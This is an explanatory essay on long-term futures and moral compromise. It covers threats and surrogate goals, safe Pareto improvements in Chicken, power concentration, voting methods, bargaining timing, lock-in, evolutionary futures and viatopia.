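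Game theorists study this problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to dare or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which each driver gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1.

The game has three equilibria, in which neither driver can do better by changing strategy alone. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves, but if each driver expects to be the one who dares, they crash. In the third, each dares with probability 1/6, so they crash one time in 36. Two rational drivers can therefore crash even though both most want to avoid it.

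People may also misjudge each other because they have different information. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that threateners may know more about how much carrying out the threat would hurt them, while targets may know more about how bad it would be for them compared with giving in. Superintelligent advisers could make such mistakes rarer, but they would help less if each side thought it could gain by committing first.

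Forethought says that very little has been published on threats and that it hasn't studied the problem in depth, despite its importance. Learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely, so researchers are reluctant to publish. This is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves others unable to judge how serious the problem is or whether anyone has a good solution.

### Refusing to give in, and laws against extortion

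If everyone knew that Bob would never give in, Alice would have nothing to gain by threatening him. But Baumann warns that extortionists might punish people for adopting this policy, to discourage others from adopting it. Bob would also have to recognise threats reliably, or he would turn down good trades. And if Alice didn't believe him, or had already committed herself to carrying out the threat, his refusal would lead to the harm he feared.

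Governments could outlaw threats instead. MacAskill notes that legal systems often treat a threat to commit a crime as a crime, and that most have some concept of duress, which covers people who sign contracts because they have no reasonable alternative. But the law allows many other kinds of pressure. Bob can legally tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness would distress her. Since no legal system has drawn a line that excludes all value-destroying threats, MacAskill suspects it may be very hard to draw one objectively.

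A law could ban the harmful acts themselves, so nobody would have to work out why Alice was mistreating animals. But people would have to agree on what counts as harm, and someone who wants distant galaxies to stay empty might see every new settlement as terrible. Banning everything that anyone considers terrible would rule out much of what other people want, but a narrower ban on what nearly everyone considers terrible might not protect Bob, because most people might not care about the animals. Forethought also doubts that rival groups would necessarily agree to such a law or keep it in force, since those best at making threats would have the most to lose.

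### Giving extortionists something harmless to threaten

Another approach is to make threats less harmful when people carry them out. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the target of a death threat adopts a *surrogate goal*, something meaningless that she cares about as much as staying alive, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses his demands and he carries out the threat, the only result is a harmless ball of metal.

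According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's overview *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently suggested something similar.

People can't easily choose to care about platinum spheres, but they might be able to give such a goal to an AI system that bargains for them. Bob's system could treat it as equally bad for Alice to burn some of her own resources or to mistreat animals. If threats led to 1% of all resources being burned, the future would be worth 0.99, however heavily bads weighed against goods. If that 1% had instead been used to produce bads, and bads weighed 100 times as much as goods, the future would be worth −0.01.

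Alice could still extort as much from Bob after he adopts a surrogate goal, and Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't solve this problem. He thinks the new goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive, since threateners would make more threats if the goal helped them and might punish Bob if it hurt them.

Alice must also believe that Bob's system has the surrogate goal. People often judge what others care about by what they do, but Bob doesn't want his system to waste resources protecting something meaningless. If the system never acts on the surrogate goal, Alice may decide to threaten the animals after all. Baumann hopes developers could build advanced AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect. Bob also may not know which threat would take Alice fewer resources to carry out. He can make the surrogate goal a more tempting target, but this weakens his bargaining position.

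When many people are involved, a surrogate goal may not attract the same threats as the original goal. A threat to kill someone also frightens her relatives. If each relative has chosen a different surrogate goal, an extortionist may prefer the death threat because it puts pressure on the whole family.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on giving surrogate goals to AI systems. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens either to harm a person or to burn an equal amount of money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, it threatens to burn the money. The researchers tested whether language models gave in to both threats equally often.

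Simply instructing the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training on examples worked best. A three-step method did almost as well. In it, a model first detects the threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model.

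These results show that developers can teach a model to respond correctly, at least in simple cases. The models were already old when the results appeared in 2026, and they could only give in or refuse. Bob's animals would be protected if an extortionist believed in the surrogate goal and threatened it instead of the original one, but the experiments didn't test whether this would happen.

### Agreements that help however people bargain

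Surrogate goals are an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves nobody worse off and can make someone better off, no matter how people would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the general theory in 2022. Later work builds on it, including *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), which studies when one game is sure to have a better outcome than another, even if nobody can predict how people will play either.

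Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this could work in Chicken. They give the second driver a third option, to concede, which leaves the first with 8 and the second with 0. Without an agreement, the second driver would never concede, because swerving is always better. But the drivers can agree in advance to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and then to act and pay each other according to a fixed rule.

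| What the drivers write | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First writes "dare", second writes "swerve" | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First writes "swerve", second writes "dare" | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

For example, if only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average of −2.

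The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. In the equilibrium where each dares one time in six, they dare as often as before, but each driver's average payoff rises from 2.7 to about 3.8 and the chance of a crash falls from 2.8% to 1.2%. The drivers don't have to agree on who would have won without the deal.

The two parties must make binding promises before either commits to daring. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that people can verify afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies computer programs that bargain for people and can renegotiate when they would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome.

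There may also be several safe improvements that favour different people, so the parties can argue over which to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common, but tended to make choosing between them harder. The games had two players and known payoffs, whereas a bargain over the universe could involve billions of people who don't know what others want or can do.

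### Whether compromise is to blame

Alice can threaten Bob whether or not they try to compromise. She only needs to know what he cares about and be able to harm it. Threats are therefore a problem in any world where several powerful groups want different things. Widespread convergence would remove much of the reason for threats, although people who shared a moral view could still threaten each other for selfish reasons. A single ruler would have no rivals to threaten, but the future would then depend on that ruler's values.

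Compromise could make threats easier. To find good trades, people have to reveal what they care about and how much they would give up for it, and an extortionist could use the same information. But a promise not to make threats is also a compromise, and many groups could gain from it because carrying out a threat wastes resources and harms its target.

Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up a lot. If bads weigh 10 times as much as goods and all other resources would be used perfectly, it is worth giving up as much as 11% of all resources to prevent threats that would have used 1%.

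## How power, procedure and timing decide whether compromise works

Even without threats, people with the correct moral view can shape a bargain only if they have some power when it takes place. Forethought lists concentration of power as one of the main obstacles to compromise, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the correct view.

### Whether anyone at the table holds the correct view

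Suppose a share *p* of all people hold the correct view, and *k* people chosen at random have all the power. The chance that at least one of those *k* people holds the correct view is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Number of power-holders | 1 supporter in 10 people | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
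| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

Forethought's minimum for partial convergence is one in a million. A random group would need about 693,000 members to have an even chance of including at least one supporter of a view that rare, and about 3 million for a 95% chance.

If the correct view is bounded and easy to satisfy, one supporter may be enough. A thousandth of the universe contains about 10¹⁹ star systems, and just nine would satisfy the bounded view described earlier.

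The supporters' average share of power is the same however many people rule, and on a linear view a 1% chance of controlling everything is worth as much as a certain 1%. But MacAskill points out that a single ruler has nobody to trade with. In the earlier example, altruists were 1% of the population and ended up with about 10% of the universe, because most people sold their distant galaxies. If all the altruists hold the correct view and nobody else creates anything valuable, that bargain produces a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. With one randomly chosen ruler, the expected value is 1%. Crossing the threshold for a mostly-great future adds no value of its own, so the bargain is 10 times better even though it has no chance of reaching that threshold and the random ruler has a 1% chance of producing a best feasible future.

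Real power-holders aren't a random sample of the population. People usually gain great power by seeking it, and MacAskill thinks those likely to become dictators are more prone to sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Suppose 1 person in 100 supports the correct view, but supporters are only a tenth as likely as other people to gain power. The chance that at least one of 100 power-holders supports it would fall from 63% to about 9.5%, roughly the table's result for a view held by 1 person in 1,000.

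Members of a ruling group also tend to resemble each other. If 100 politicians belonged to 10 parties, and everyone in a party shared one moral view, the group's moral views would be no more varied than those of 10 people. Bias in who gains power could also help the correct view, for example if voters chose leaders for their wisdom.

Under widespread convergence, the number of rulers would matter much less. If 90% of people would come to hold the correct view and act on it after reflection, a randomly chosen dictator who reflected would have a 90% chance of doing so. But a dictator might never reflect. MacAskill notes that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to opponents, and a dictator can ignore opponents. So if people converge because they argue with each other, there is little reason to expect a dictator to do the same.

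### Whether one ruler could do better than many

MacAskill generally wants to spread power more widely, but he describes an argument against this in a footnote. In the five-factor model, the average future is worth 1/32 if the factors are independent. If one person made every decision and did equally well on all five factors, the average score on each factor would still be 1/2, but the average future would be worth 1/6, because a few possible rulers would get everything right.

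A single ruler could therefore be somewhat worse at each decision and still produce a better future on average. In the model, the advantage disappears only when the ruler's average score on each factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.36.

MacAskill finds this argument intriguing, but he urges caution because centralised power has a terrible record. The model also leaves out the worst rulers, since no future in it can be worse than extinction. If one ruler in 10 created a future worth −2 and the rest still averaged 1/6, the overall average would be −0.05. And a ruler might do well on some factors and badly on others, perhaps by creating a free and happy society that mistreated its digital workers.

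### What a vote can rule out

Spreading power among many people doesn't guarantee that minorities can trade. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people could ban something they have little use for but a minority values highly. MacAskill gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which are illegal to distribute in most rich countries, although he thinks they are arguably not very harmful to society.

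Suppose 99 people would each give up one unit of wealth to prevent a strange new civilisation in a distant galaxy, while one person would give up 1,000 to create it. The group would vote 99 to 1 to ban it. But if the one person could pay the others two units each, or 198 in total, all 100 would prefer that deal to a ban.

A constitution could allow such payments or protect certain activities from majority votes. But if it protected everything a minority valued highly, the majority would have to pay people not to create suffering minds.

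The voting method can also determine whether a compromise wins. Suppose 100 people rank three plans for the distant galaxies:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Leave them empty | Settle half | Settle all |
| 35 | Settle all | Settle half | Leave them empty |
| 25 | Settle half | Leave them empty | Settle all |

Under plurality rule, where each person votes for one plan, leaving the galaxies empty wins with 40 votes. It also wins under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the plan with the fewest first choices and transfers its supporters' votes to their second choices. Yet 60 people would rather settle half the galaxies than leave them empty, and 65 would rather settle half than all.

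MacAskill thinks other methods are far better, including the Schulze method and approval voting. Under the Schulze method, settling half would win because it beats each of the other plans in a two-way vote. Under approval voting, people can vote for as many plans as they like. If everyone approved their first two choices, settling half would get all 100 votes.

MacAskill knows of no major institution that has made much use of the research on voting, apart from some adoption of instant-runoff voting, which he says experts don't rate highly. Changing the voting method would change who has power, so people who benefit from the current one tend to resist. He therefore thinks a method chosen early could last a very long time, even if later advisers knew of a better one.

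### Choosing what people want or what they think is right

Voting can be used to give people what they want or to find out what is right by combining their opinions. Forethought points out that these two uses can lead to very different results. Suppose 70 out of 100 people would benefit from owning digital workers, but 60 of the 100 believe owning them is wrong. Ownership would be legal if everyone voted for what benefited them, but illegal if everyone voted for what they thought was right. Forethought adds that people might instead vote to show loyalty to their social group.

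Pooling opinions works well when people are more likely to be right than wrong and make their mistakes independently. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If each has a 45% chance instead, the majority will be wrong just as often.

If only a minority comes to hold the correct view, a society that decides by pooling everyone's opinions will probably reject it. A bargain would at least give the minority a share of the resources. Pooling works better for questions that most people could answer correctly with good information, such as whether a settlement would make its inhabitants miserable.

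### Why it matters when people bargain

The result of a bargain also depends on what people already have when it begins. As Esteban and Sakovics explain, the mathematician John Nash described a bargaining problem by how well each side would do under every possible agreement and how well each would do if they failed to agree. The outcome if they fail to agree is called the *threat point*. Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the threat point.

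People can reach a similar result without calculating this product. According to the lecture notes *Behavioural Economics*, if two equally patient people take turns making offers, the division they agree on approaches Nash's solution as delay matters less to them.

Suppose A and B are dividing a pie of 10 units, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. B's satisfaction equals the number of units B receives. A badly wants the first unit but cares little about the rest, so A's satisfaction from *x* units is min(*x*, 1) + 0.01*x*. Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives A 1 unit and B 9, for a product of 1.01 × 9 = 9.09. Giving A a second unit would lower the product to 1.02 × 8 = 8.16, and giving A half a unit would lower it to about 4.8.

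Now suppose A already owns 1 unit, so they bargain only over the other 9. If A gets *x* more, A gains 0.01*x* and B gains 9 − *x*. The product of their gains is largest when *x* is 4.5, so they split the 9 units evenly.

| When they bargain | A ends up with | B ends up with | A's satisfaction, as a share of the maximum | B's satisfaction, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A has anything | 1 | 9 | 92% | 90% |
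| After A has 1 unit | 5.5 | 4.5 | 96% | 45% |

The early bargain is near-best for both A and B. Under the late one, B loses half of what the early one would have given, and A hardly gains anything. A would get the same share even if each extra unit gave A only a billionth of a unit of satisfaction because, as Nalebuff (2019) explains, in simple cases like this Nash's solution rescales the gains so that each side's largest possible gain counts equally.

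Forethought argues that if people bargained now, most might be content with goods that quickly satisfy them, leaving much more for those with linear views. But once people are very rich, they will already have those goods and may want an equal share of everything else.

An early bargain helps B only because A would have nothing without a deal. If each would own half the pie anyway, no division could make one better off without making the other worse off. B would get 5 units whether they bargained early or late. (A and B also want the same thing, so B has nothing else to offer A.)

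A different rule could change the result too. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) proposes that each side score a possible settlement by the chance that a randomly chosen one would be no better for them. The two sides then choose the settlement that makes the lower of their scores as high as possible. In a simplified version where the only options are fixed divisions of the pie, all equally likely, A and B would each get 5 units. B would get 4 fewer units than under the earlier rule and A's satisfaction would rise by only 0.04, though the division may seem fairer.

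### Agreeing before people know what they will want

Another reason to bargain early is that people don't yet know what they would value after long reflection. MacAskill suggests this might make them more willing to accept a widely endorsed process now than after they have reflected.

Suppose two people know that one of them will end up with A's preferences and the other with B's, and each has an equal chance of either. If they agree to give 1 unit to whoever becomes A and 9 to whoever becomes B, each will get, on average, about 91% of what they will want. An even split would give them 73%. Both should therefore prefer the unequal division, although whoever becomes A would later prefer an even split.

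Bargaining early to insure against a change in values works only if people admit that their values might change. Someone who is sure that their religion is true may see no reason to insure against losing their faith. Waiting also has an advantage, because more people might reach the correct view if they had time to reflect before bargaining.

The agreement must also remain binding after people learn what they want. That conflicts with MacAskill's advice to make major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, with renewal required after, say, 20 years. He cites a letter in which Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. He also cites Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite network, which began with interim agreements. These helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and negotiations over permanent agreements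 started five years later.

If the deal between the two people expired after they had reflected, whoever became A could demand half the pie. They could avoid this by making a lasting agreement on how to divide the resources, but leaving open how each would use their share. But a lasting division would be hard to correct if it turned out to be unfair or left out beings who did not yet exist.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

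MacAskill calls lock-in a large amount of predictable *path-dependence*, meaning that events that could easily have gone differently have lasting effects. He uses a definition by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the future becomes locked in when people go from being quite unsure how it will turn out to seeing far fewer likely outcomes. Society can keep changing after that. If it mattered in the very long run whether the United States or China became the dominant power, settling that question could be a form of lock-in even if the winner's government later changed completely.

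MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make such effects last much longer. A dominant government could train an AI system to understand and enforce its constitution, then put the system in control of the police and army. It could store copies in many places so that nobody could destroy them all. As the system learned, the government could reload the original version to check that the newer version's goals hadn't changed. He compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution.

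People could also stop dying, or design their successors to share their values. A dictator wouldn't need to monitor citizens designed never to rebel. Even without a dictator, each generation might pass its moral mistakes on to the next.

A government doesn't need all this technology at once. In one of MacAskill's examples, leaders who can probably keep power for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more. If their chance of losing power stayed at 10% in each period, they would almost certainly lose it eventually. But if it started at 10% and halved each period, they would have about an 81% chance of keeping power forever.

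Settling space could have a similar effect. MacAskill thinks it is more likely than not that star systems will be easier to defend than to conquer, partly because defenders would see an attack coming from light-years away. They could also surround their system with dust, which would endanger anything moving at close to the speed of light. If so, the first owners could keep their stars indefinitely. They could still trade stars or give them away, but what a group could gain by trading would depend heavily on how people first divided the stars.

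MacAskill estimates, by judgment rather than calculation, that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems taking control. If he is right, a large part of the bargaining may have to happen before people have had much time to reflect.

Some compromises also need lock-in. The galaxy bargain would be worth little to the minority if the majority could cancel it after securing the Milky Way. But the technology that could protect a good settlement forever could also make a bad settlement permanent.

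### Futures that nobody chooses

Competition may also prevent people from carrying out any agreement. In *Will humanity choose its future?*, Assadi (2023) defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone only partly satisfied doesn't count as one, since the parties chose it.

His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers, so most people probably wouldn't have chosen the change if they had been able to decide together.

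The same thing could happen in space. Groups that used some of their resources for art, wisdom or happiness might lose out to groups that used everything to reproduce and claim more territory. Even if everyone had agreed on how to use the galaxies, those who kept to the agreement could end up with very few of them.

Assadi describes three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let each group ignore its competitors. If competition would inevitably decide the future without any of these, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as the absence of all three. Suppose someone gives a world government a 50% chance, coordination a 50% chance if there is no world government, and a defensive advantage a 50% chance if there is neither. The chance of an evolutionary future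 is then at least 12.5%. With 80% chances instead, the minimum is 0.8%.

In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) thinks it is unclear whether competition or deliberate government will decide the future. He adds that ending large-scale competition would probably not end suffering.

Preventing an evolutionary future could create other obstacles to compromise. A world government could concentrate power, and a strong defensive advantage could make the first division of the stars permanent. Coordination between several powers best preserves the variety of views that compromise requires, but it depends on rivals trusting each other or being able to enforce their agreements.

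### False beliefs that people cannot correct

People with good values can still ruin the future if they are wrong about the facts. Forethought worries that some false beliefs might spread more easily than true ones and discourage people from questioning them. For example, someone who believes in a conspiracy may treat all evidence against it as part of the cover-up. MacAskill adds that people might one day be able to alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief. Some might do so to prove loyalty to a religion or political party.

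Such beliefs could also spoil a bargain. Suppose a group gives up most of its galaxies in return for a promise that the digital minds in the rest will be happy. If everyone wrongly believes that a certain kind of machine is conscious, the other side could fill those galaxies with machines that feel nothing, sincerely believing that it was keeping its promise. The two sides might never discover the mistake.

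### Whether someone who expects no convergence should seek power

If great futures are rare and other people are unlikely to come to share someone's values, that person might conclude that they should gain as much power as possible. Forethought considers this argument in three scenarios:

- **Almost no convergence:** even in good conditions, beings who start with different preferences hardly ever come to agree.
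- **Human convergence:** humans generally come to agree with each other, but aliens and AI systems generally don't agree with them.
- **Broad convergence:** a fairly high share of humans, aliens and AI systems come to agree.

Forethought thinks human convergence is the least likely of the three. It recommends acting mainly as if broad convergence were true, because a person can usually achieve more in that scenario.

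In its example, someone has a billionth of all power in a world with almost no convergence. They might influence major decisions or benefit from trade, so the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if they had all the power. If they spend their life seeking power and end up with 100 times as much, the future will be worth a millionth instead.

Forethought compares this with broad convergence, where humanity has an 80% chance of survival and, if it survives, the future is worth 10% of its potential. It asks whether a lifetime's work could raise the chance of survival by more than one part in 100,000, or the value of the future by more than one part in a million. The table compares these changes with seeking power.

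| What the person achieves | Calculation | Gain, in millionths of the best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much power, with almost no convergence | 10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 |
| Chance of survival rises from 80% to 80.001% | 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Value of the future rises from 10% to 10.0001% | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.80 |
| Value of the future rises by a millionth of its current level | 0.8 × 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08 |

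The figures are roughly right if "one part in a million" means a millionth of the best feasible future. If it means a millionth of the future's current value, the gain is only about a twelfth as large as the gain from seeking power.

Forethought thinks a person could do more than this by working on survival or on improving the future, but doesn't estimate how much more. If 20,000 people could together remove the whole 20% risk of catastrophe, each would raise the chance of survival by an average of one part in 100,000. If they could remove only a tenth of the risk, each would achieve a tenth as much. So the claim is plausible if few people work on the problem and they can reduce the risk a lot, but less so if catastrophe is very hard to prevent.

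The comparison also depends on how likely each scenario is. If someone thinks almost no convergence is nine times as likely as broad convergence, work that matters only under broad convergence must achieve nine times as much in that scenario to be equally worthwhile. It would have to raise the chance of survival by about nine parts in 100,000.

MacAskill admits in a footnote that the argument fails for anyone who is already extremely powerful. It is therefore least likely to restrain the people whose ambitions are most dangerous. Suppose a ruler has 1% of all power and could get another 1%. Even ignoring trade, this would add about 1% of the value the ruler could get by controlling everything. To match that under broad convergence, the ruler would have to raise humanity's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which would halve the risk of catastrophe.

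Forethought's second reason for acting as if broad convergence were true is that a person might care more about the future if it were. MacAskill expects that he would then be much more likely to have strong preferences about the whole cosmos. With almost no convergence, he would expect his values after reflection to stay closer to common sense. Forethought calls this reason much more debatable, and it does depend on the person. It doesn't apply to someone who would want to fill every galaxy with bliss whether or not anyone else agreed. But someone with common-sense values probably wouldn't need much power to get what they wanted.

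MacAskill also gives reasons against seeking power that apply in any scenario. People are more willing to help with a goal they share, and they distrust those who seem to want power for themselves. Someone who gains power may be tempted to misuse it or surround themselves with people who never criticise them. They may also misjudge their own motives, since evolution may have favoured people who sincerely believed they would use power well. Finally, shares of power always add up to 100%, so if everyone with an unusual view tried to take power from the others, they would waste resources and most would fail.

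These aren't reasons to avoid all influence. MacAskill points out that campaigners against slavery and for women's right to vote spent decades building influence, and that well-meaning people can be too trusting of people who aren't. He favours gaining influence in ways that depend on being right, such as public argument. He also favours building institutions that spread power and help people cooperate.

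### Aiming for a place from which to choose

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill suggests that people who don't know what the best future would look like could aim for viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that might be. The word means "by way of this place". He compares humanity to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to see where they are before deciding where to go.

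MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. One is to design a perfect society and aim for it. He rejects this because many past utopias now look terrible, and any designed today would probably look terrible to later generations. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill thinks people can't use this approach to decide what to put first when many huge problems arrive together. For example, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer.

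His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. It also includes keeping many possible futures open, reflecting on values, and holding debates in which better arguments tend to win. MacAskill and Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from disaster and work out what a good future would be. Forethought now treats this as one possible kind of viatopia.

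The forum essay *why viatopia is important* argues that viatopia could win support from people who would find a full programme of reflection unrealistic or politically unacceptable. It describes a global constitutional convention that could keep extending its deadline as people found more to consider, but notes that MacAskill had written little about the idea at that point. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill also discussed practical steps and argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any one country or company doing so alone.

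One objection to this idea is that nobody can easily check whether a society is on track for a near-best future without knowing something about where it should end up. Another is that if people's values would never converge, a society on track by one person's standards might be badly off course by another's, unless it also had a good way to reach compromises. Finally, MacAskill wants to keep many futures open, but he also wants the arrangements that do this to be hard to overturn, which would make them a kind of lock-in.

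Some items on the list may also conflict. If everyone becomes very rich before they bargain, they may be like A after securing the first unit, wanting little except an equal share of everything else. That could make it harder for people with linear views to gain from trade. People could avoid this by agreeing on how to divide distant resources before they become rich, but they would then have to agree before they had the time and security to reflect.
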